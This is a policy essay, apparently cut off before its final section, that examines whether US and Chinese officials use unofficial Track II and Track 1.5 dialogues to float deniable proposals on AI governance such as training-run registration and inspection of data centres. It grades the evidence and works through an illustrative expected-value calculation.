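# Track II Meetings as Deniable Trial Balloons for AI Governance Proposals

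## Unofficial diplomacy on AI and the claim about trial balloons

Track II diplomacy is the practice of holding unofficial talks on international problems between people who do not represent their governments, such as scientists, think-tank staff and retired diplomats or generals. Such talks ran alongside nuclear arms control for much of the Cold War. Since about 2019, a number of them have dealt with artificial intelligence, many of them between Americans and Chinese. Former officials and journalists say these meetings let a government test how a rival would react to an awkward idea, such as letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Officials have a participant raise the idea, and if the response is bad, the government can say it never proposed anything. An idea raised in this way is called a trial balloon. The historical record on whether officials have used Track II meetings for this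 purpose is patchy.

Diplomats number the tracks by how closely governments are involved. Track I means official talks between governments, in which a delegate's words can bind or embarrass the state. Track II talks include no government representatives. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials attend in a "private capacity", meaning they speak as individuals and not for their governments. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, dates the terminology back about forty years. Its example of a Track II success is the 1993 Oslo Accords, which grew out of unofficial discussions that Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization later took over as official negotiations.

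Journalists often use "Track Two" loosely for the whole network of informal meetings, including those that officials attend, so a claim that "Track II" achieved something may be about Track 1.5. The difference matters for judging what officials knew and wanted.

Universities and think tanks host most of the meetings. The host picks the participants and raises the money, largely from foundations and private donors and sometimes from governments. The line between state and non-state is harder to draw on the Chinese side because the universities and institutes that send participants are mostly public bodies. Scott Kennedy takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He told NPR in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that such talks need some government support on both sides to work.

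Many hosts apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Some also keep the guest list private. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology who attended several AI meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people there speak more candidly and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. But the rule leaves little on the record, so outsiders lack most of what they would need to tell whether an official stood behind an idea.

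No general rule requires participants to report back. Americans who once served in government tend to brief former colleagues informally, and hosts may circulate a summary. In a Track 1.5 meeting, the officials hear everything themselves. Chinese participants from state institutes presumably write reports for their superiors, but outsiders rarely see these reports.

### The dialogues on AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and international security since 2019, in one of the longest-running AI dialogues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists and, unusually for such dialogues, publish joint statements. INHR, a non-governmental organisation, runs a dialogue on AI and biosecurity. In 2023 a private mediation group convened meetings in Geneva between Chinese experts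 and staff from the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere.

A Track 1.5 series also covers AI, among other topics. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the third round took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with Chinese government agencies and think tanks on one side and the New York-based Asia Society among the American participants.

The latest count of Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West is twelve. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gave this figure in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, citing Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Presumably fewer are purely US–China dialogues.

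Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation on these topics would be valuable. The former officials thought a productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two of them, nuclear risk and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. A survey of thirteen people found through personal contacts and referrals cannot establish much, but the difference is in the direction one would expect. It is a reason not to treat warmth in an unofficial meeting as a sign of what a government would accept.

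### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The talks produced no joint statement. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US export controls on AI chips. At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At least one Track II participant gives unofficial meetings much of the credit for that statement.

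After that the channel lapsed. Asia Society blames its staffing, saying that the generalist diplomats and White House aides who ran it lacked technical capacity and authority over the most advanced models. Geopolitechs says the channel lapsed because the new Trump administration was lukewarm about safety talks and more interested in chip controls. Both accounts could be true, but the second needs fewer assumptions.

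China was the first to announce a revival. On 19 May 2026, shortly after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same summit covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. However, Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in television interviews that AI guardrails were under discussion. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had still announced few details.

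When the new talks did begin, they began inside the trade negotiations. On 24 September 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ("First" refers to that mechanism; Geneva was more than two years earlier.)

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced outcomes that both governments confirmed in writing. Citing a White House fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting by November, and would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports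 the same two outcomes and places the next round in November. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel. It is also unclear whether anyone would answer. Kimmel notes that when the US defence secretary tried an existing crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. That would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker, because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that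 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the agreement to Bessent alone and cites no agreed text. The story also doesn't mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed open. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

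Official talks have produced a dialogue, an incident channel and two statements about human control of weapons. None of these requires either government to tell the other about a training run or to allow inspections.

### Registration and inspection

Training-run registration requires developers to report large AI training runs to an authority. Developers train a model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips. The usual trigger for registration is the total number of calculations, because developers can estimate it in advance and it roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required US companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission at 10^25. An international version would send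 all or part of these reports to a foreign or shared authority.

Even a short entry in such a register could tell a competitor the size and timing of a company's next model, which is a trade secret, and show a rival state roughly how far the country's AI development has progressed. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worry about accidental disclosure of this kind at unofficial meetings, and their reasons also apply to a register. A state that knows its rival's strengths and weaknesses can invest in getting around the strengths, attack the weaknesses, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain. Guest and Williams also point out that deliberately disclosing military capabilities has sometimes stabilized relations between states, so secrecy is not always safer. Kimmel judges that China is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control has traditionally needed.

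International inspection goes further, with foreign or international personnel, or their instruments, checking whether a state is keeping an agreement. The familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and account for the material there. AI inspectors might count the chips in a data centre, read logs of the chips' activity, attach monitoring devices, or test a finished model for dangerous abilities. Guest and Williams include institutions like the IAEA among the subjects that Track II participants could discuss with little risk of leaking secrets, although admitting inspectors would be much riskier than discussing them.

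A large data centre may hold customers' data, government work and a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, which a thief can copy. Military secrecy is a serious obstacle to foreign inspection. The US executive order of June 2026 on advanced models provides for a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities because, according to Asia Society, published thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. US nuclear laboratories test Anthropic's models for proliferation risk in a Top Secret environment. A foreign inspector checking the same abilities would be asking for information that the US government keeps from its own public. Some states also object on grounds of sovereignty to foreign officials having any right of entry, whatever they would see, and no technical safeguard fully answers that objection. Many American companies are uncomfortable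 even with their own government's classified review, though it is voluntary.

### The claim in four premises

If governments cannot comfortably propose such measures, perhaps somebody else can do it for them. Set out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Some ideas are too costly for a government to propose.
2. An unofficial voice can raise such an idea without committing anyone.
3. The reaction reaches officials and tells them something.
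4. Officials have used meetings in this way.

Trump's remarks show why proposing AI guardrails can be politically risky. Asked by Fox News in May 2026 about guardrails with China, he said he wanted some, but that it was hard to put them on while the two countries were competing, as Geopolitechs reports. After he said that on television, offering to open American data centres to inspectors would hurt him politically at home. A Chinese official who took up such an American proposal might have to answer the suspicion, which Kimmel describes, that these deals are a covert way to contain China's rise. But risk alone does not lead a government to float a trial balloon, because it must also be interested in the idea. When officials never raise an idea, they may simply not want it.

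An American professor with no government role can plausibly speak unofficially without committing anyone. This is less clear for a serving officer at a Track 1.5 meeting, or for a researcher at a state institute whose remarks the other side may take for policy.

Kennedy told NPR that the talks give participants "a sort of road map" of the other side's views and likely reactions, and can raise awareness of its red lines in policy circles. This knowledge is useful if it reaches someone who can act on it and if the experts in the room react as their government would.

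The last premise needs evidence from actual cases, because reasoning about incentives cannot establish it. NPR reports that governments sometimes use Track II as a back channel or as a low-stakes way to float ideas. On a back channel, authorised messengers speak for their governments in secret, whereas a floated idea has no acknowledged owner. In NPR's example of floating ideas, China had cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, before taking the matter into formal channels. Her account is first-hand evidence of the practice, but the ideas concerned the format of talks, which is very different from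 asking either country to register training runs or admit inspectors.

Officials also have other reasons to value such contacts. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, defended the official AI talks to an Asia Society audience by saying they show Washington where China is going and where it is failing. A government would have the same reason to welcome unofficial meetings, even with no proposal to test. Officials may also just tolerate a meeting that does them no harm, or adopt a phrase from it years later. From outside, any of these can look the same as a test, because an idea appears first in an unofficial meeting and later in an official text.

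## What makes an unofficial proposal a deniable trial balloon

*Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* describes more fully how officials float ideas. It is a guide for donors from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and it draws on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers. One interviewee explained that state A's officials may suggest that participants "float" an idea to find out whether state B is interested. If B's side treats the idea as open to discussion, A's diplomats may raise it in the official talks. If B's side rejects it, A's diplomats have avoided an embarrassment that could have set those talks back.

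The interviewee is anonymous and describes a general pattern, with no country, date or idea attached. Founders Pledge also has a stake in the matter, because it has made or advised on grants to several US–China dialogues, including the Brookings–Tsinghua one and INHR's. So the passage is poor evidence that anyone has actually done this. It is a good basis for a definition, though, because it breaks the practice into steps. An unofficial proposal is a deniable trial balloon if it meets four conditions:

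1. Prompting: officials ask someone to raise an idea, or knowingly let it go ahead, because they want to learn the reaction before deciding whether to adopt it.
2. Unofficial voice: the person who raises the idea has no authority to commit the government.
3. Report-back: the reaction reaches officials who can use it.
4. Freedom to disown: the government can still disclaim the idea at a tolerable cost.

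Prompting is the hardest of these conditions to establish. Governments know about many unofficial meetings and stop few of them, so knowing about a meeting in advance cannot be enough. Officials must know roughly what idea someone will raise, and they must want to learn the other side's response. In April 2023 Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and two colleagues spent several hours in New York with Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, discussing how the war in Ukraine might end. NBC News reported that the Biden administration knew of the discussions but had not directed them, and that the Americans briefed the National Security Council afterwards. *Unofficial meetings with Russian officials isn't diplomacy—it's a trap*, a post on the blog Pwn All The Things, quotes the report. The Americans had no authority, they reported back, and the White House was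 free to disown them. But nothing in NBC's account suggests that the White House had an idea it wanted to try out on Lavrov, so this was not a trial balloon.

A speaker's unofficial status is clearest when a professor or a retired general speaks at a Track II meeting, and less clear at Track 1.5 meetings. Jennifer Staats writes in the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* that Track 1.5 meetings are a chance to get feedback on "trial balloon" policy ideas and improve them before they enter the official process. The official who wants feedback may also be the person who raises the idea, and only the convention that officials speak in a private capacity separates the two roles. The idea is still a trial balloon, but a less deniable one because everyone in the room can guess where it came from.

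Report-back is so routine that it reveals little about anyone's purpose. Founders Pledge found that both sides tend to assume that participants will brief their governments, even when no official attends. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former senior US official who takes part in a dialogue on military AI assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for China. He or she did not mind, because a report sent through intelligence channels would arrive faster. Another participant, interviewed by Founders Pledge, may be less comfortable with this, and described some dialogues as "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. For a trial balloon, though, the reaction has to reach someone with a say in whether to pursue the idea, and an intelligence report may never be passed on to the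 diplomat who wanted an answer.

### Practices that look similar

In independent advocacy, a participant promotes an idea because they want governments to adopt it, not because an official asked them to. Much Track II work takes this form. Founders Pledge thinks the strongest case for funding dialogues is that they draw policymakers' attention to neglected problems, and it calls them, on some levels, "simply multi-pronged advocacy". An advocate may well tell officials how the other side responded. This gives officials the same information as a trial balloon would, but they did not arrange the test.

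Officials may also borrow an idea years after participants in an unofficial meeting came up with it. In *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), Peter Jones, a scholar of unofficial diplomacy at the University of Ottawa, gives the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. People who had attended unofficial meetings between Iranians and Westerners could recognise ideas from those meetings in the deal, and some later worked on the official talks. Jones thinks the meetings probably did not cause the deal but certainly helped prepare for it. This could all have happened without any official asking participants to raise the ideas.

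A trial balloon is meant to leave the listener unsure whether a government sent the messenger, whereas a back channel depends on the other side believing that one did. John Major's British government, for example, began secret discussions with the Irish Republican Army (IRA) through intermediaries while Major was telling the House of Commons that talking to its leaders "would turn my stomach". Those contacts would have been of little use if the IRA's leaders had thought the intermediaries were speaking only for themselves.

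Governments also gather intelligence at unofficial meetings without proposing anything. Founders Pledge lists some of the clues, such as who attends, who defers to whom, and how people's faces change when an arms control proposal comes up. It also quotes a review of the Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogues that says Americans benefit from them because China publishes so little about its nuclear forces. Intelligence gathering is hard to distinguish from a trial balloon when a participant asks, at an official's suggestion, how Beijing would respond to a proposal for inspections. The question is a trial balloon if the official is considering such a proposal and intelligence gathering if the official is only curious about Chinese thinking, but the participant might word it the same way in both cases.

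Officials can also test an idea by leaking it to the press, which is the more familiar kind of trial balloon in domestic politics. But the journalist will usually report that officials are considering the idea, and a government that uses a Track II meeting wants to hide that fact. A leak also reaches legislators, allies and the public at the same time as the rival, whereas a closed meeting gives officials some choice over who hears the idea first.

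### The Chinese warning of 2020

A case from 2020 is a harder test of the definition. That year, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker who was then working at the Defense Department told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had signalled this fear through unofficial dialogues with American institutions, some Track II and some Track 1.5. According to this person, the signals reached the department's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming.

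Other accounts of the episode leave out the dialogues. According to Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*, senior Pentagon officials learned of the Chinese fears from intelligence in mid-October 2020, and Mark Esper, the defence secretary, told his policy office to quietly reassure Beijing. CBS News reported that General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then repeated the reassurance at Esper's direction in a call to his Chinese counterpart on 30 October. Milley later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "an entire body of intelligence" had convinced the Americans that China was misreading them, according to The Washington Times (2021). The South China Morning Post also attributes Milley's call to intelligence, which in its account showed that the Chinese military had raised its alert levels.

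These accounts do not contradict the former policymaker, because that body of intelligence could have included reports from people who attended the dialogues. But the dates fit poorly, since Founders Pledge places the episode in the summer and the others in October, and only one person, who is unnamed, credits the dialogues.

Even if the former policymaker is right, the episode gets no grade as a trial balloon, because Beijing was sending a warning rather than proposing anything. On that account, Chinese officials prompted the message, people without formal authority delivered at least some of it, an answer came back, and Beijing could have denied sending anything, so all four conditions hold on a loose reading. But Beijing wanted Washington to know that it was afraid, and the warning could work only if the Americans believed that it reflected the views of Chinese officials. A scholar's private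 worry about an American attack would hardly have led the defence secretary to act. An authorised warning sent by an unofficial route is closer to a back channel. Beijing may also have been watching for a response, but if so it was testing American intentions and not an idea of its own.

### Who can deny what, and to whom

R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, has made the boldest claim for deniability. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast published on 1 July 2026, his colleague Ryan Hass asked him how he answers people who doubt that outsiders can advance such discussions. Edelman replied that Track II participants can safely explore possible policy overlaps because "governments have total deniability in the outcomes of those processes".

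Edelman's claim about "outcomes" is about right for statements of policy, because nothing that private citizens agree on can bind a government. A government can truthfully say that an idea still under test is not its policy, and saying so does it little harm. It would be lying, however, if it denied any involvement after its officials had asked someone to raise the idea. Edelman compared Track II to a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, in which he was involved for years, and noted that governments could adopt some of the group's conclusions or walk away. But governments nominate the experts in such a group, so they can hardly claim that they played no part. The comparison supports only the freedom to reject an idea. A government that secretly prompted an idea also needs to hide its own role, and Edelman offered no evidence that Track II lets it do so.

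George Shultz, US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, used both kinds of denial. In the foreword to Jones's book on Track II, which Global Brief quotes, Shultz recalled that more than once he had officials tell a foreign government that Washington "had nothing to do with" an initiative and did not endorse it. Presumably these denials were true. He thought them necessary because he feared unofficial talks would confuse others about the US position. His fear suggests that foreigners do not reliably assume private citizens speak only for themselves. But if a government disowns some initiatives, a rival may take its silence about another as approval.

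How well a denial works depends on who hears it. A rival government may disbelieve a denial, but the denial still works if that government is unable or unwilling to hold the other side to the idea. Deniability protects China less than the United States. Founders Pledge writes that Chinese participants inevitably attend with the Communist Party's permission, and that supposedly non-governmental ones have close ties to the party-state. In formal sessions they often read prepared statements that follow the party line, and they may speak more candidly afterwards. An American who hears something new in one of those statements has good reason to think that somebody in Beijing approved it. But participants who have permission to attend haven't necessarily been told to raise a particular idea, and their informal remarks may be their own.

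Chinese participants can also misjudge Americans. Founders Pledge notes that they sometimes appear to overestimate the White House's influence over the other branches of government and the media. Someone who believes that may also assume that an American professor is carrying a message from the government, and the US government would then have to disavow a proposal it knew nothing about.

A rival can also publish what it has heard. Esper sent his reassurance quietly in October 2020, but on 29 October the South China Morning Post reported that Beijing was saying the Americans planned no attack, and a Chinese defence ministry spokesman had described the reassurance to the press (Responsible Statecraft, 2021). The publicity did Washington no obvious harm, but Beijing could just as easily have publicised an unofficial American suggestion to open data centres to Chinese inspectors.

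Officials have more trouble evading legislatures, because committees can question them under oath. When a book published in 2021 described Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart, Senator Marco Rubio demanded that President Biden dismiss Milley, who then had to explain the calls to the Senate. Those calls were official acts, so the parallel is loose, but an official who had asked a professor to float the idea of inspections could face similar questions and would have to admit it or lie. Major's statement to the Commons shows how much a leader may be willing to deny at first, since he later defended the secret contacts in his memoirs.

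Axios adds that it was unclear whether anyone at the Pentagon had told President Trump or the White House about the reassurances to China. So a president could sincerely deny knowing about an idea that one of his officials had prompted. Such a case would still meet the prompting condition if the official had a say in whether to adopt the idea. Otherwise, the official would be just another advocate.

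Allies may take offence even when the denial is true. After NBC reported the meeting with Lavrov, several Ukrainians were angry with the US government for discussing their country's future without Ukraine's knowledge, according to Pwn All The Things, although the White House had not directed the talks. The public is easier to deal with while a meeting stays closed, because few people know to ask about it.

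The signatories of a public statement, such as those IDAIS produces, cannot disown it, although their governments can, and everyone learns of the idea at once. Founders Pledge values joint statements partly because they may put stronger pressure on governments, which is an aim of advocacy. A government that wants to find out discreetly whether an idea is acceptable would do better to start in private, although officials could encourage scientists to publish a statement and watch the response. When a scientist at a Chinese state institute signs, one can reasonably infer that their superiors did not object, but this tolerance does not show whether anyone in government wanted to know how foreigners would react.

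Hosts have reason to refuse to carry a government's idea because, according to Jones, those who act as agents for others soon get a reputation for being untrustworthy and cannot continue. Officials can get around this by approaching a single participant without telling the host, but then they have to choose the participant. Jones describes what practitioners call the "autonomy dilemma", in which people with close ties to government can easily get ideas to officials but are less likely to think independently of them. Closer ties also make it less plausible that the government knew nothing about a trial balloon.

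### The Logan Act

American participants also have to consider the Logan Act of 1799. Congress passed it after George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor and political opponent of President John Adams, went to France on a private peace mission. Logan insisted that he had claimed no public authority, but Adams's supporters thought he had misled the French about how much support they had in America. The act makes it a crime for a citizen to communicate with a foreign government "without authority of the United States" in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the US, or to defeat US measures.

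*The Logan Act* (2020), a Justice Department opinion written for the attorney general, concluded that the act is constitutional and enforceable. It also found that prosecutors had charged only two people under the act, in 1803 and 1852, and had convicted neither. The Congressional Research Service knew of no one else charged. The 1852 case collapsed after Mexico's president refused to hand over the letter the accused had sent him. Pwn All The Things considers the act dead law and a prosecution under it almost certainly unconstitutional.

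In theory, someone accused under the act of floating an idea for the government could defend themselves by showing that officials had authorised the approach, but this would expose the official role that the government wanted to hide. Given the record, nobody is likely to face that choice. The act has more effect on how hosts behave. Partly because of it, Founders Pledge advises hosts to make very clear that they are unofficial and to keep their own governments informed. A host who follows this advice will talk to officials before and after a meeting whether or not the officials want to test an idea.

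### Four grades of evidence

Officials rarely announce that they are testing an idea, so their purpose usually has to be inferred. A four-step scale makes it possible to compare cases:

- Grade 1: an archived instruction, or an official's own account of floating an idea.
- Grade 2: a participant's account of officials asking them to raise an idea.
- Grade 3: evidence that participants consulted officials beforehand and briefed them afterwards.
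- Grade 4: only the order of events, with an idea appearing first in an unofficial meeting and later in official policy or negotiation.

Each case gets the highest grade that its evidence supports. The grades measure how well the evidence shows that officials used a meeting to test an idea, not how much the meeting achieved, so a meeting that supplied the central idea of a treaty might still get grade 4.

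Sarah Beran's account of floating ideas about how to resume military talks with China is grade 1 evidence. Such evidence is rare because it destroys the deniability that officials wanted. An official who wants a professor to raise something has good reason to ask in conversation and keep no note. If someone does write the request down, the document may stay classified for decades. Officials who talk about it tend to do so after leaving government, when the admission does them less harm.

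Cold War cases are harder to compare with AI cases because historians have had half a century or more to find evidence about the arms control meetings of the 1960s, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began only in 2019. A recent case with grade 3 evidence could move to a better grade once archives open or officials retire. Officials' accounts also need some caution, because a former official may remember an improvised conversation as a plan. A written instruction from the time is better evidence than an interview years later, although both are grade 1.

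Participants have more reason to talk and to exaggerate. Saying that officials asked them to raise an idea makes them seem important, and hosts can raise money more easily if they can show that governments use their meetings. Founders Pledge, which is sympathetic to Track II, concedes that self-promotion makes some claims about Track II's successes hard to evaluate. Participants can also be honestly mistaken. An official who says over lunch that it would be interesting to hear what the Chinese think of an idea may just be making conversation, but the participant may believe they have been asked to raise it.

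Claims of influence are easy to mistake for grade 2 evidence. One anonymous participant in the AI dialogue told DefenseScoop that, without Track II, Biden and Xi would probably not have agreed on anything about AI at their November 2023 summit. The participant argued that the subject was so complicated that officials first had to get comfortable recommending it to their leaders. This claim of influence may be true, but the participant did not say that any official had asked for an idea to be raised. An account of a request deserves more weight if the participant names the official and the idea, if the participant recorded it before the outcome was known, or if someone else who was there confirms it.

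The same dialogue is a good example of grade 3 evidence. In May 2024 the American team went to Thailand hoping to finalise proposed standards for testing and evaluating military AI. DefenseScoop reported that the team discussed its plans with Pentagon policy and emerging technology officials beforehand and was due to meet them again to discuss the outcome. The officials may have wanted to know how the Chinese would respond to the standards. They may equally have been listening politely to respected former colleagues, or checking that nobody would say anything damaging. Founders Pledge recommends such briefings for all dialogues, so a briefing can't be used to identify the few dialogues in which officials had a test in mind. It does show that officials knew of the plan and could have objected, which the order of events cannot show.

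With grade 4 evidence, other explanations are usually just as good. Experts who face the same technical problem may reach the same solution separately, participants may join the government and take their ideas along, as some of those who worked on the Iran deal did, or a negotiator may have read a paper. Statistics don't settle which explanation is right. Founders Pledge cites a study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt, which found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts accompanied it. But Founders Pledge treats this as weak evidence, since less intense disputes may attract more mediators and be easier to settle anyway. The study also concerns only whether unofficial talks help, which they could do without anyone in government having used them to test an idea. Even on effectiveness, USIP's *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of the research on unofficial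 dialogues, finds some of the evidence dubious and other parts missing.

Often there will be no evidence above grade 4. How strongly this suggests that officials had no part in the idea depends on how likely evidence would have been to surface if they had. Suppose, for illustration, that before looking, a researcher sees a 50% chance that officials tested an idea at a certain meeting. If they did, and the meeting was recent, the chance that a record or an admission would be public by now might be 10%. Finding nothing should then lower the probability of a test only to about 47%. For a meeting in the 1960s, with many of the archives open, the chance of public evidence might be 60%, and finding nothing should lower the probability of a test to about 29%.

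A lack of records is not a sign that officials often test ideas at Track II meetings and hide it well, because officials who had never done so would leave no record either. An official denial is not much more informative, because a government would issue one whether or not it had prompted the idea.

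## What a deniable test can tell a government

Officials have good reason to test an idea at an unofficial meeting only if the reaction could change what their government does next. If they would learn very little from the reaction, the test is wasted effort, and the claim that officials run such tests should require stronger evidence.

The argument that a deniable test is worth the effort depends on what officials learn from it. A rejected formal proposal embarrasses a government at home and shows how far it was willing to go. Rejection does less harm when the proposal is unofficial, and if the reaction raises officials' estimate of the rival's interest, a formal proposal that looked too risky may become worth making.

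### What a refusal costs

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of domestic political costs in 1994. He argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down faces "audience costs" because people at home punish the retreat. These costs also make public threats more believable, since a leader who is bluffing has more to lose by speaking in public. Fearon was writing about threats in a crisis, and a leader whose offer is turned down has not retreated from anything. Opponents can still call the offer naive, but the term "audience costs" fits a rejected offer less well than people who borrow it tend to admit.

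American opinion polls also suggest that offering to talk carries little political risk. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84–88% of Americans supported arms control talks with Russia and China, with little difference between the parties. In January 2026, two weeks before the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons expired, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for two advocacy groups. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported in *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits with Russia* (2026) that 85% of Trump voters thought the president should accept Russia's proposal to keep to the limits for at least another year. But neither result concerns foreigners inspecting American data centres. Smetana and colleagues also found that people knew little about specific agreements, so their support might fall if opponents campaigned against the details.

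A bargainer who openly offers a concession usually loses in two ways, as Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics (2003) point out in *Mediation*. The bargainer accepts a smaller share and also looks weaker, which encourages the other side to hold out for more. They analyse a way around this problem for two players who are dividing a gain, when neither knows the worst deal the other would take. Each player tells a mediator in confidence what they would settle for, and can later improve the offer but not withdraw it. The mediator reveals nothing until the offers are compatible and then announces the deal, so neither player sees the other's concessions unless they lead to a deal.

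This can work, but it may not. The players may ignore the mediator's help and hold out until one of them gives in completely. Holding out is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by behaving differently. They can also reach compromises in equilibrium, as long as players who cannot concede anything are not too common. In the simple cases that Jarque and colleagues calculated, holding out was the least efficient equilibrium. Among the others, those with more possible compromises left the players worse off overall.

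A trial balloon offers much less protection. The rival's experts hear the idea whether or not their government has any interest in it. The person raising it is also rarely neutral. Yamaguchi notes that real intermediaries often share the interests of one side, as a retired American official at a US–China meeting does. And a government can drop a trial balloon at any time, whereas the players in the model have to honour their offers. Jarque and colleagues added that rule because otherwise each player would keep checking whether the other was offering a compromise, without keeping an offer of its own open. Two governments that both floated ideas freely might do the same.

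A host could get closer to the model by asking each of the two governments in confidence whether it would accept, say, a shared register of training runs, and telling them the result only if both agreed. A government that said yes and heard nothing would know that the other had refused, while the one that refused would not find out how the other had answered.

Public deniability does little to protect a government's bargaining position. Even if a denial satisfies Congress, Chinese officials who privately suspect that Washington is behind the proposal have already learned what it might concede.

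### A worked example

Suppose the US government is considering whether to propose that the United States and China notify each other of large training runs. The numbers here are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Officials think there is a 25% chance that Beijing is receptive, meaning that it would accept a formal proposal. Acceptance is worth 20 units to them, a public rejection costs 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. The value of proposing outright is:

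0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = 5 − 7.5 = −2.5

So they should say nothing. They would need to think the chance was above one in three before a proposal made sense.

Now suppose they can float the idea first, at an expected leak cost of 1. This could be a 10% chance of a leak that does as much damage as a public rejection. Suppose also that they read the reaction correctly 80% of the time, whether or not Beijing is receptive. Out of 100 such cases, Beijing is receptive in 25 and appears so in 20 of them. It is unreceptive in 75 but wrongly appears receptive in 15. That makes 35 favourable reactions, of which 20 are genuine, so a favourable reaction raises the chance that Beijing is receptive from 25% to 57% (20 ÷ 35). If the officials go on to make a formal proposal only after a favourable reaction, the float is worth:

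0.20 × 20 − 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 4 − 1.5 − 1 = +1.5

At 60% accuracy, there are 15 genuine favourable reactions and 30 false ones. The chance rises only to 33%, and the float is worth:

0.15 × 20 − 0.30 × 10 − 1 = 3 − 3 − 1 = −1

If *a* is the accuracy, the formula with these figures is 5*a* − 7.5(1 − *a*) − 1, or 12.5*a* − 8.5, which equals zero when *a* is 68%.

| Accuracy | Chance of a favourable reaction | Chance Beijing is receptive, given a favourable reaction | Value of the float |
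|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 33% | −1 |
| 68% | 41% | 41% | 0 |
| 80% | 35% | 57% | +1.5 |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | +2.75 |
| 100% | 25% | 100% | +4 |

The best choice also depends on how hopeful officials are at the start. With 80% accuracy and the same costs, floating the idea is best only if their initial estimate is between about 17% and 58%. Below that range, genuine favourable reactions are too rare to justify the risk of a leak, and above it, the government does better to make the proposal at once. Foreign inspection of data centres may well fall below the range at present, unless officials think an inspection agreement would be worth far more than 20 on this scale. So the most intrusive ideas, which people usually have in mind when they praise deniable testing, are not necessarily the best candidates for it.

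Officials would also struggle to find out how accurate their readings are. If they propose an idea after a favourable reaction and Beijing refuses, they learn that the reaction was misleading. But they drop an idea after an unfavourable reaction, so they never find out whether Beijing would have accepted it.

### Why a deniable reaction is hard to read

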